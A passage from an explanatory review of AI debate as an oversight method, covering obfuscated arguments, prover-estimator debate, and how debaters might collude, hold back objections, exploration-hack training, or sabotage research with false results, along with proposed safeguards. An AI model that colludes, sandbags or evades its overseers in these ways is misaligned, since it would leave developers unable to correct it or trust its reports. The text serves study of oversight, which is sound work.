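Each passed check multiplies the score by 1/p, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. The person accepts the claim when the score reaches 20. If the claim is false, it passes each check with probability at most p, and a failure sets the score to zero, so the average score never rises above 1. The score therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, whatever answers the model gives and however it adapts to the questions.

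This protection can take a lot of work. Suppose that a schedule breaks only one of its 100 requirements, and that the organiser performs 90% of checks correctly. A random check then has q = 0.99 and p = 0.991, so the organiser needs 332 passes to reach 20. If only half of the questions are random and the rest follow hunches, the number rises to about 665. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker, since it takes 200 checks and would catch the conflict 99% of the time if the organiser's mistakes were independent. Random questions are a poor way to find a single flaw, whether it is a conflict in a schedule or the unfair clause in the contract.

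Long reviews also put true claims at risk of rejection. The paper's only guarantee is that a true claim is at least as likely to pass as it is that every answer is adequate and every check is correct. With 332 checks at 90% accuracy, that guaranteed probability is practically zero.

Random checks work better when each one is likely to expose an error. To check a claimed product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. A wrong product passes this check at most half the time. In one example, a person who multiplied the matrices directly would accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time because of slips, which misses the 5% target. Five random checks with the same total effort lower that maximum to 3.3%, and the person would still accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. These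 figures depend on assumptions about how mentally demanding each task is. If direct multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would also meet the target.

Applying the guarantees to a real conversation requires knowing how likely each check is to expose a false claim and how reliably the person performs it. Guaranteeing that true claims pass also requires knowing how often the model gives an adequate answer. Average success rates aren't enough, because a model could give accurate answers in a form that makes them hard to check. Nobody has measured these quantities for human reviewers. The paper's simulations used a second language model in place of the person, and that model didn't follow the prescribed checks or the scoring rule.

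## What if neither debater can find the flaw?

If an argument has only one flaw, random questions rarely find it, and an opposing debater does better only if it knows where the flaw is. Because real debaters have limited computing power, a dishonest one can use an argument so long or confusing that neither side can find the mistake. Barnes and colleagues called this the long computation problem. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano were calling such arguments obfuscated.

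### Knowing that an argument is wrong, but not where

An obfuscated argument has a great many steps, and a few wrong ones are enough to make its conclusion false. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong, which sounds weak to a judge.

Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. Without friction, both jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side relied on Bernoulli's principle, that a fluid flowing at a constant height has lower pressure where it moves faster. This seemed to imply that one pipe had higher pressure, which would make its jet reach further. Barnes was pretty sure this was wrong but couldn't say which step failed.

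The judge could have preferred the argument about perpetual motion because it was the simpler of the two, but debate is meant to spare the judge that kind of comparison.

Barnes and Christiano then tried to build obfuscated arguments deliberately and, as far as they could tell, succeeded for every physics question they had been studying. They drew each argument as a tree of claims and subclaims. At the early branches, they saw no easy way to tell which half of the tree contained the mistake without reading every claim.

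This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't come from a careful experiment. Barnes told Filan in a 2021 interview that the team had written a number of these arguments and judged from reading them that a debater could get good at making them. The team hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. In a 2025 comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes thought it plausible that the method wouldn't work for every false claim. The honest debaters might also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

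### How to build an obfuscated argument

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the method with formal logic. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false and that neither side can settle. The debater then claims that A is true and that A implies F.

Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, it can't imply a false conclusion, so the second claim is false. If A is false, the first claim is false but the second is true, because logicians treat any implication with a false premise as true. The debater then supports each claim with two more, chosen so that a true claim never depends on a false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

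In a physics debate, the debater looks for a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. It argues for this subclaim and repeats the process. After many rounds, it is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

### Eight errors in 1,024 boxes

Barnes and colleagues also describe a counting problem. Suppose the question is how many documents in an archive of 1,024 boxes mention a certain company. Both debaters can count one box exactly and estimate the number for any group of boxes. They know from an index, which the judge can't check, that the total is 5,000. The dishonest debater says 5,008.

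1. The dishonest debater estimates that the two halves of the archive contain 2,510 and 2,494 such documents. These figures add up to 5,004, which is four short of its claim, so it adds two to each and presents 2,512 and 2,496 as exact counts.
2. The true counts, which neither debater knows, are 2,507 and 2,493. The honest debater has the same estimates as its opponent. Both of the stated figures are two above these estimates, so it has no reason to challenge one half rather than the other and picks at random.
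3. The dishonest debater splits the chosen half in the same way. After ten rounds, one box is left, and the judge counts it.

Suppose the full argument overstates eight boxes by one document each and is right about the other 1,016. Each box is equally likely to be the last one, so the honest debater reaches a faulty box with probability 8/1,024, or about 0.8%. We can also get this figure by following the choices. Each random choice keeps half of the remaining errors on average, so three choices reduce eight errors to one. The honest debater then has to guess right seven more times, which has a probability of 1/2⁷.

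The dishonest debater therefore wins more than 99% of the time, even though its opponent knows the total is wrong. The judge would need to hold 382 separate debates to have a 95% chance of seeing the lie exposed.

### Why cross-examination doesn't help

Cross-examination works when the defender has an answer that it would rather keep flexible, such as what it meant by "between 5 and 10". In the archive debate, the earlier copies have no such answer. They all say the first half contains 2,512 documents, so there is no contradiction to quote. If the opponent asks which boxes are wrong, even a truthful copy would have to say it doesn't know.

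The proof that cross-examination extends debate to NEXP assumes that the opponent already knows where the defender's account is wrong. The rule that lets a debater give up part of its score to choose the next topic also depends on this knowledge. An honest debater who can't find the mistake keeps giving up points and never wins them back.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time can establish only the answers to problems in MA, a class that resembles NP but lets the verifier toss coins. They had hoped debate would let people trust arguments far too long for anyone to write out. They now thought people could trust an argument only when a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. For that, the argument must either be short or fail only when it has many flaws.

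### Honest arguments can look the same

The judge can't reject an argument just because the other debater says it contains a mistake, since a dishonest debater can say this about an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with a debate about whether RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number, has smaller prime factors.

The honest debater runs a test that can show a number has factors without finding them, and gives a short proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without knowing something about the factors, and nobody has found a practical way to factor such numbers. The dishonest debater then says that the honest debater's proof must contain a mistake too, but can't say where.

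Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could probably convince the judge that a mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart, because both kinds were long and could fail through a few errors. Two honest arguments had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win on the final claims, and that is probably too much to expect.

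An expert may sense that an argument makes a problem needlessly messy. This feeling comes from solving many similar problems, so it is hard to justify to someone who hasn't.

UK AISI's *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things that debate would need to become a reliable way of training AI systems. Researchers have proposed two partial remedies:

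- **Let debates end undecided.** In 2023, researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed this for debates in which neither side makes a complete, convincing case. It stops the judge from rewarding an obfuscated argument, but it may also help a debater who wants to avoid losing. Barnes told Filan that forced draws were as worrying as dishonest wins, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless.
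- **Test the defender on similar problems.** *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the opponent write a related problem to which it already knows the answer. For example, it could multiply two primes and ask the defender which range contains a factor of the product. If the defender can't tell, the judge has little reason to believe its claims about RSA-2048. This idea works for some kinds of problem and fails for others.

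### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a protocol in which the opponent doesn't have to find the mistake. The prover, Alice, breaks her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true, and Alice can earn a reward by showing that his probabilities are wrong.

First, Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the true answer is yes. The protocol then randomly draws "yes" or "no", using Bob's probability for "yes", and gives Alice a small initial reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then deals with one claim, starting with the question itself.

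1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims. An agreed rule, such as a majority vote, determines whether the claim is true once the truth of each subclaim is known.
3. Bob gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims. This also gives a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. The protocol draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule. The outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false.
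5. Alice receives rᵏ × s × (outcome − Bob's probability for the claim). Here s is 1 if she said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right".
6. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

The number k counts down to 0 in the last round, when a human judges the remaining claim in place of the random draw. Because r is less than 1, the possible rewards grow as the debate continues. Bob's score is always the negative of Alice's.

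In step 5, Alice earns a reward for noticing that Bob's probability for a claim doesn't fit his probabilities for its subclaims. The last round also uses a safeguard like cross-examination. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for the final claim, so Alice can't adapt the evidence to what Bob has said.

### Doubting an argument without finding its flaw

Suppose Alice gives a false answer and supports it with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her answer to be right. One is false, but neither debater has any idea which. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have to guess which one is false, and he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

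In prover-estimator debate, Bob gives a probability of 10% to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false, and rules out the rest. Each subclaim then has a 90% chance of being true, but Alice's answer has no chance of being right. Bob's probabilities are consistent with each other, so Alice has earned nothing so far.

Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say in which direction 90% is wrong. Suppose she says that it is too low. Nine times out of ten, people judge the subclaim to be true, and she gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Otherwise, they judge it to be false, and she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

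0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

If Alice says "too high", the signs reverse and the average is still zero. To average more than zero, she would need to know more than Bob about where the flaw is. In the archive debate, Bob could likewise say that each box's figure has a 99.2% chance of being right and still be certain that the total is wrong.

### How an honest prover earns a reward

Now suppose Alice is honest and the question is whether most of nine trials show that a drug works. Six do and three don't, so the right answer is yes. Each subclaim is about one trial, and people can judge it directly. Let r be 1/3, which makes the initial reward 1/9.

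If Bob tells the truth throughout, Alice earns only the initial reward of about 0.11. Suppose instead that he says there is a 10% chance that the answer is yes. The initial reward then averages about 0.01, and Alice says his probability is too low. Bob has two main options.

- **He tells the truth about the trials.** The draw then always shows a majority in favour, and Alice gains 1/3 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.3. The last round adds nothing, because Bob's figures for the individual trials are correct.
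- **He keeps his story consistent.** The majority must now fail in 90% of draws. Bob can arrange this with the smallest errors by saying that in 90% of cases, a random two of the six favourable trials are wrong. Each of these six then has a 70% chance of being right. Alice gains nothing in this round, but she picks one of the six and says that 70% is too low. People confirm that the trial shows that the drug works, and she gains 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

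Either way, Alice averages about 0.31, nearly three times what she would have earned if Bob had been honest. Since her gain is Bob's loss, he does best by telling the truth.

### When small doubts add up to a large one

Bob would have lost much less by taking the second option if Alice's argument had depended on a hundred subclaims, all of them necessary. He could have made the conclusion look false by doubting each one by only about 1%, and Alice would have gained very little by proving him wrong about any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest argument to be stable, meaning that small doubts about its subclaims don't greatly change how likely its conclusion looks.

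Let M be the agreed rule and z the true answers to the subclaims. Let z′ be any random set of answers in which each one has a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρ × ε.

If ρ is small, small doubts about the subclaims can cause only a small doubt about the conclusion. This holds however the errors are linked, as when Bob says that exactly one of ten subclaims is false. The protocol sets r to 1/ρ.

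The argument about the nine trials is stable with ρ = 3. The majority reverses only if at least two of the six favourable trials are wrong. If two of those six, chosen at random, are wrong, each has a 1/3 chance of being wrong and the conclusion is always wrong, so an error of 1/3 in each favourable trial becomes an error of 1 in the conclusion. In a large body of research where two thirds of the studies support a drug, ρ is 4.

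A proof with ten necessary steps is much less stable. Suppose exactly one step is wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of the ten. Each step then has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the proof always fails, so ρ is 10. For a proof with a thousand steps, ρ is 1,000. A majority vote can also be unstable. Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that 50 of 99 papers support, which a single bad paper can overturn, so ρ is 50.

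For a pull request, a stable argument might consist of many overlapping tests. Bob may doubt that any one test proves much, but together the tests still make it likely that the code works.

### What the theorem promises

The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers arguments with d levels of subclaims. It has two parts.

- **Completeness:** If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can earn at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, even if Bob has unlimited computing power.
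- **Soundness:** Whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with computing power comparable to hers can limit her average reward to

P[her answer is right]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

Designers can make η as small as they like, but a smaller η requires a more powerful Bob. If Alice answers 60% of the questions correctly, she can earn little more than 60% of the reward she would earn by answering them all correctly. Developers could therefore use her average reward to check whether training had worked.

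Soundness doesn't require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments, Bob can still keep her from earning a reward by lying, but she may not be able to earn one by telling the truth. The protocol then fails to recognise some correct answers.

Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected an error in an earlier version of the theorem. The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that one subclaim is true given that others are true. The new definition uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. For example, when Bob says that exactly one of ten subclaims is false, he gives each a 90% chance of being true, but if he learned that nine were true, he would give the tenth no chance.

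### What the theorem leaves out

The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to train one. The procedure starts with a Bob who gives every combination of subclaims the same probability. Whenever Alice has a profitable strategy, the probabilities are adjusted to prevent it, and this repeats until none is left. Nobody could carry out this procedure on a hard problem, because each adjustment uses the true answers, and finding those would take exponential computing power. An early attempt to train language models in these roles didn't produce the behaviour the theory predicts.

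The bound on Bob's size also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the theorem is mainly useful for arguments that split each claim into very few parts. The rewards also shrink quickly. With ρ = 4 and five levels, an honest Alice is guaranteed an average of only 1/4,096 per debate, which developers would have to detect among much larger random gains and losses.

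The guarantee also depends on the order in which the two sides adapt. Alice settles on a strategy, and Bob then finds the best reply to it. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest imitating this order by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so Bob may do badly on a particular one.

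Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Irving, discussing the summary he wrote with Brown-Cohen, said this should hold if the two are similar models and Bob can see Alice's reasoning. If Alice is much stronger, she may be able to spot errors in Bob's probabilities that he can't. A reader also objected that if people consistently misjudge certain kinds of claim, Alice can steer the debate towards those claims. Bob would then have to disagree either with the human judges or with his own earlier estimates.

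Barnes admired the technical work but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. A judge could avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The original challenge was to avoid being fooled without rejecting honest arguments, and Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the 2020 examples. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could identify when the debaters would have known where any mistake was. It could then accept the proof about the primality test, where a mathematician can quickly see whether a step is wrong, and reject the claim that no range contains a factor.

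Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical proofs are often unstable. They suggest that debaters could write the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean, where a computer can check them, and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. It isn't yet clear how many practical questions have stable arguments. Evidence from many sources helps, but Brown-Cohen and Irving point out that a judge may struggle to tell whether the sources are independent.

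### Picking a subclaim at random

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. In it, Bob only has to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, and no longer has to estimate whether any of them is true.

1. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. If her answers don't lead to her claim under the agreed rule, she loses.
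2. Bob calculates how sensitive the claim is to errors in her answers. If the result is above an agreed limit ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion. Alice then has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After d levels, people judge the last subclaim. Alice wins if they agree with her.

Bob calculates the sensitivity by giving each subclaim a weight of zero or more, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. Mathematicians call this fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is stable. Bob then picks each subclaim with a probability proportional to its weight.

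Suppose Alice says that six of the nine trials show that the drug works. Bob gives each of these six a weight of 1/2 and the others zero, so the sensitivity is 3. If her conclusion is false, she must be wrong about at least two of the six, and Bob has at least a 1/3 chance of picking one of those. If she had said that only five trials were favourable, one error could reverse the result, so the sensitivity would be 5 and she would lose immediately under a limit of 3.

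At each level, Bob has at least a 1/ρ chance of staying on a false claim, so over d levels he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1/1,024. An honest Alice with a stable argument never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a lie. With about 4,700 repetitions, Bob catches a false answer 99% of the time. Each repetition needs at most one human judgement, however many subclaims each claim has.

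| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What must Bob work out? | Probabilities that Alice can't show to be wrong | How much each subclaim matters to the conclusion |
| Who picks the next subclaim? | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Where does the guarantee hold? | On average over many questions | On every question, with enough repetitions |
| When is honesty the best strategy? | When Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob adapts to it | Whatever the other side does |
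| What happens to a true but unstable argument? | Alice may earn little or nothing for it | Alice loses |

In the new protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is each side's best choice however the other plays. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, but they report no training experiments.

The new protocol is still no better than picking a claim at random when it comes to finding a single hidden flaw. Suppose an argument splits every claim into two parts that must both be true, as in the example from formal logic. The sensitivity at each level is 2, so after ten levels the chance of finding one false claim among 1,024 is 1/1,024.

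Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this general kind can do much better. They treat Bob and the judge as a team that can learn about the final claims only by asking for human judgements. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and all the final claims are different, a team that is right with probability 1 − e needs at least (1 − 2e)ρᵈ judgements. For 99% accuracy with ρ = 4 and five levels, the minimum is 1,004 judgements, compared with about 4,700 for their protocol. They call the protocol instance-optimal because the number of judgements needed depends on the argument Alice actually gives.

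The limit might not apply if Bob could use his own knowledge to narrow the search. The first debate protocols relied on him to know exactly where the flaw was, whereas the new one doesn't use his knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol in between could benefit from a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice but can't always find her mistakes.

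## Can the participants collude or hold back what they know?

A debater who knows exactly where a flaw is may still not tell the judge. Suppose Alice writes a pull request with a security hole in it, and Bob reviews it for the judge. The judge could be misled in four ways:

- Bob sees the hole and says nothing, to spare Alice.
- Bob reports the hole, but the judge favours Alice and ignores him.
- Bob saves an objection for his last message, so the judge never hears Alice's answer to it.
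- Bob misses the hole because he is a copy of Alice and makes the same mistakes. Neither of them means to mislead anyone.

### What silence costs Bob

Zero-sum reward is the first defence against debaters who go easy on each other. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to debate maths problems, the judge voted eight times on each solution. Each debater's reward was its share of the votes, so the two rewards always added up to 1.

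Suppose Alice's solution is wrong. She would get seven votes if Bob said nothing and two if he pointed out the mistake, so silence cuts Bob's reward from 0.75 to 0.125. Agreeing to take turns staying silent doesn't help either. If Alice and Bob each ignore one of the other's mistakes, each receives 0.875 + 0.125 = 1 over the two debates. If they point out the mistakes instead, each receives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Their combined reward is fixed, so no deal can leave them both better off.

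When one model plays both roles, as in this experiment, its combined reward is 1 whatever it does. It still learns to object because training compares different versions of the same message. Kenton and colleagues picked one turn of the debate at random, generated several versions of it and updated the model using only those. A critique that exposes the mistake is therefore compared with critiques of the same solution that don't.

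In one test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and told Bob to argue for whichever verdict was false, which meant defending her mistakes. At first, Bob often missed obvious errors or accepted faulty maths. The reward used in training still overcame Alice's instructions, and her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in debates where neither debater had such instructions. Bob, however, kept inventing errors, and the judge, which the researchers had deliberately weakened, believed him. The researchers considered this a fairly mild test because the bad behaviour came from a prompt and not from earlier training.

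### When an inconclusive debate costs both sides

A designer who wants clear debates might decide that both debaters lose if the judge ends up confused. This can make silence pay.

Suppose Bob knows about a real flaw that is hard to explain. If he says nothing, each debater wins half the time. If he explains it, he wins 45% of the time, Alice wins 25%, and the other 30% of debates are inconclusive. A win is worth 1 point and a loss 0. The table gives the average rewards.

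| Reward for an inconclusive debate | Bob says nothing | Bob explains the flaw | Bob's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a point each | Alice 0.50, Bob 0.50 | Alice 0.40, Bob 0.60 | Explain |
| Nothing for either | Alice 0.50, Bob 0.50 | Alice 0.25, Bob 0.45 | Say nothing |

If debaters get no points for an inconclusive debate, both do better when Bob keeps quiet, and they don't have to agree on this beforehand. In this example, he gains from silence whenever an inconclusive debate is worth less than a sixth of a point.

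Awarding each debater more than half a point for an inconclusive debate has the opposite effect. At 0.7 each, both would rather confuse the judge than accept an even chance of winning. Awarding exactly half a point each keeps the game zero-sum, but allowing draws may not improve training. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with draws did no better than training without a critic.

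Some researchers doubt that the participants should be opponents. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a method in which AI consultants work together to reduce their disagreement to simple points that the judge can check. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. Cooperation can evidently help a weak judge, but it is riskier as a basis for training, because participants rewarded for agreeing get the same reward when they agree on something false.

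### Is zero-sum reward enough?

Some researchers think that worries about collusion treat AI models too much like people. Training scores each debate separately and reinforces whatever got a higher reward in that debate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. A program trained on single rounds of this game learns to betray. By the same reasoning, a debater trained on single debates has no reason to do a favour now for a reward later. This argument doesn't apply when an inconclusive debate earns zero reward, because Bob's silence then benefits him in the same debate.

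Others worry that a model may have aims beyond the debate. Both debaters might want to hide an ability from their developers or avoid being changed by training. The game is then zero-sum in points but not in what the debaters care about. In the example with eight votes, Bob would stay silent if he valued secrecy more than the 0.625 points he would lose.

Debaters who want opposite outcomes can also cooperate if they disagree about the facts. If each debater expects a vague line of argument to help their own side, both will pursue it. This is less likely between copies of one model, because they mostly have the same beliefs.

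Experiments often do not address this question. For example, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how debate performs as models become more capable, assumes that the debaters oppose each other. Some evidence suggests that training can fail to remove unwanted behaviour. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that researchers can make models that resist reinforcement learning, although monitoring can detect simple forms of it.

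### Would a silent debater be losing reward?

Buhl and colleagues at UK AISI replied to the worry about collusion in their 2025 safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work by reporting false results. The agent works in a sealed data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

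The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate gives mostly correct answers.
3. Continued training keeps the agent's error rate low while it is in use.
4. The remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and 1% of them are harmful ones that debate misses. That makes about ten harmful actions, which is tolerable if serious sabotage would take at least fifty.

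Collusion threatens the first claim. Reinforcement learning can reinforce only what a model tries. If Bob exposes a certain kind of flaw in one critique out of 1,000, a batch of eight critiques has only a 0.8% chance of including an example. Researchers call it exploration hacking when a model deliberately avoids trying things in order to influence its training.

Buhl and colleagues propose to look for the reward that a silent debater gives up. If Bob spares Alice, he could have earned more by speaking. The developers therefore need an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that no untried strategy would have earned much more. They wouldn't have to define scheming or discover Bob's motives, only estimate how much reward he had missed. The safety case suggests several ways to do this:

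- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Have a trusted model write many critiques of the same answer and keep the best one. If it earns far more than Bob's, he has missed something.
- Keep training Bob while Alice stays the same. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back.
- Examine the model's internal structure for signs that a little more training data would greatly change how it plays.

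None of these methods is guaranteed to work yet. A trusted model may be too weak to find a flaw that Bob can see, and Bob may keep avoiding the same objections during the extra training. Buhl and colleagues call this "a major gap" in their argument. They also say it is "mostly a hunch" that exploration hacking is the main way training could go wrong, since training might simply get stuck on a poor strategy. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* lists models that withhold abilities during training as a problem for further research.

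### A test with debaters told to collude

In a 2026 test, Brown, Kirch and colleagues told debaters to underperform and collude on one topic but to answer normally on everything else. Training soon restored accuracy on the other topics, but it worked much more slowly on the chosen one, especially in longer debates.

The researchers concluded that this happened because the instruction had stopped improvement on other topics from carrying over to the chosen one, which made up only about 14% of the training questions. The debaters did not appear to have colluded successfully, since they agreed with each other less often on the chosen topic than elsewhere and the judge tended to penalise their attempts to underperform. When the researchers raised the chosen topic's share to half, accuracy recovered equally fast on both sets of questions. When they removed the instruction, improvement carried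 over almost perfectly. They used small models and multiple-choice questions, so larger models on harder tasks might behave differently.

In a companion post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues list five conditions for training to remove a behaviour such as holding back:

1. The training questions must include some that trigger the behaviour.
2. The model must sometimes act differently on those questions.
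3. Acting differently must change its reward.
4. The change in reward must change the model.
5. The change in the model must carry over to other questions.

If any condition fails, the behaviour can survive even if the model isn't trying to protect it. An exploration guarantee mainly addresses the second condition. It could show that Bob has tried every profitable objection on the training questions, but it could not show that those questions cover the topics on which he stays silent, or that what he learned will carry over to new questions.

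Developers also need to examine more than the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* explains that a transcript can convey other things to the judge even when the verdict is correct.

### When the judge takes sides

An exploration guarantee is only as good as the judge. If the judge gives Alice seven votes out of eight whatever Bob says, Bob loses nothing by keeping quiet about a serious flaw he knows of. The developers would still find that no other strategy earns him more reward. Zero-sum reward can't prevent this either, because it sets the debaters against each other, not against the judge.

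People can't judge every debate in a long training run, so the safety case uses a model that simulates human judges. Buhl and colleagues worry that this model might deliberately misrepresent human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. They point out that the model doesn't need superhuman ability, so developers may be able to show through tests that it can't carry out such a scheme.

A judge can also be biased without colluding. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a judge that always favours the same kind of claim will teach debaters to exploit it. Brown and colleagues trained a critic that had learned to go along with false answers on one topic. Two language-model judges corrected this habit slightly less well than simulated judges that caught the same share of its lapses. The researchers suggest that the language models may repeatedly err on the same questions,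 so the critic is never penalised for staying silent on them, but they haven't tested this explanation.

### Saving an objection for the last message

Bob loses reward if he never mentions a flaw, but he may gain by mentioning it late. Suppose an objection persuades the judge 70% of the time when Alice can't reply, whether or not it is sound. When she can reply, a sound objection succeeds 65% of the time and a false one 15%. Waiting until the last message therefore helps a false objection much more than a sound one, raising its chance of success by 55 percentage points rather than 5.

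*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* discusses an experiment in which critics learned to save their most valuable critique for the final turn. The post recommends two rules from American policy debate: the last four speeches may not introduce new arguments, and the team defending the proposition speaks last. The drawback of the second rule is that, in high-school debates, the defending team has only five minutes in its first rebuttal to answer two opposing speeches that total 13 minutes.

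Giving defenders the last word may also just shift the advantage to them. When Kenton and colleagues gave Alice a final rebuttal in front of a weakened judge, she learned to use bold text, capital letters and accusations against Bob. The judge's verdicts were still more reliable with the rebuttal than without it.

Ethan Elasky, in a comment on the forum post, discussed three other remedies:

- **Ban new arguments late in the debate.** Each side sets out its whole case at the start and may add an argument later only in reply to something new. The judge has to recognise which arguments are new, and a debater who notices a real flaw late can't mention it. The case must also be short enough to write out in full, which rules out the enormous arguments that debate was meant to handle.
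- **Have the debaters speak simultaneously,** as Barnes and colleagues did. Both can still save their best argument for the last round, so this works better together with a ban on new arguments.
- **Let a debater pay for another round,** as in Barnes and Christiano's later rules. Suppose Bob's last objection cuts Alice's expected reward from 0.8 to 0.4, and a reply would raise it to 0.75. Alice gains by replying if the extra round costs her less than 0.35, but the judge has more to read.

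Another option is to give the critic only one message, so that it can't save an objection for a later turn. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that when debates were used to label answers as right or wrong, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message. Removing the rebuttals hardly changed the judges' accuracy. Rebuttals might still matter in training, where a critic can learn that false objections succeed if nobody answers them.

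### When both debaters miss the same flaw

Two copies of one model are evenly matched, but Bob may find Alice's mistakes convincing for the same reasons she did. If so, he doesn't object because he doesn't see the flaw, not because he is holding back, and a stronger reward for objecting won't help unless training also teaches him to see it.

Tests can easily overstate how well Bob will do. He might find 75 of 100 mistakes that people have planted in correct answers, but only 30 of 100 that Alice made herself, because a model like him tends to overlook the mistakes she makes. It would be safer to test him on her own wrong answers to questions people have already solved.

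The judge may have the same weakness as the debaters. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* therefore recommends checking that the critic has this advantage before using debate on a new kind of task.

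A critic that writes a poor critique may still have seen the flaw. Kenton and colleagues also trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to label solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. A critic may therefore see a mistake but be unable to persuade the judge, and developers who examine only the verdicts could mistake this for the critic staying silent.

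People have blind spots too, and a simulated judge that copies people accurately will copy their mistakes. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing human judges on maths questions with known answers, although people who do well at maths may still judge other subjects badly. They also suggest letting debaters block claims that people are likely to misjudge. The debaters would have to recognise a human bias they don't share, and a dishonest debater might block a claim because people would judge it correctly.

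## Does an opponent help the judge reach the right verdict?

A critic that finds and reports a flaw hasn't helped if the judge still reaches the wrong verdict. To test whether an opponent improves verdicts, researchers compare debate with consultancy, or with a judge who gets no help. In the simplest tests, the debaters follow written instructions and get no training to debate.

The first results were poor. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Parrish and colleagues had people argue about long passages in 2022, for one round and then for two, without significantly improving the judges' accuracy. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues got better results from language models in 2024, mainly on questions about a passage that only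 the debaters could read.

The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues covered nine tasks, including mathematics and logic, with 128 questions for each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lesser ability judged. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. They were also more accurate with debate than alone when the debaters could quote a passage that the judges couldn't see. When the judges had the same material as the debaters, debate helped them slightly or not at all compared with working alone.

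### How an experiment can flatter debate

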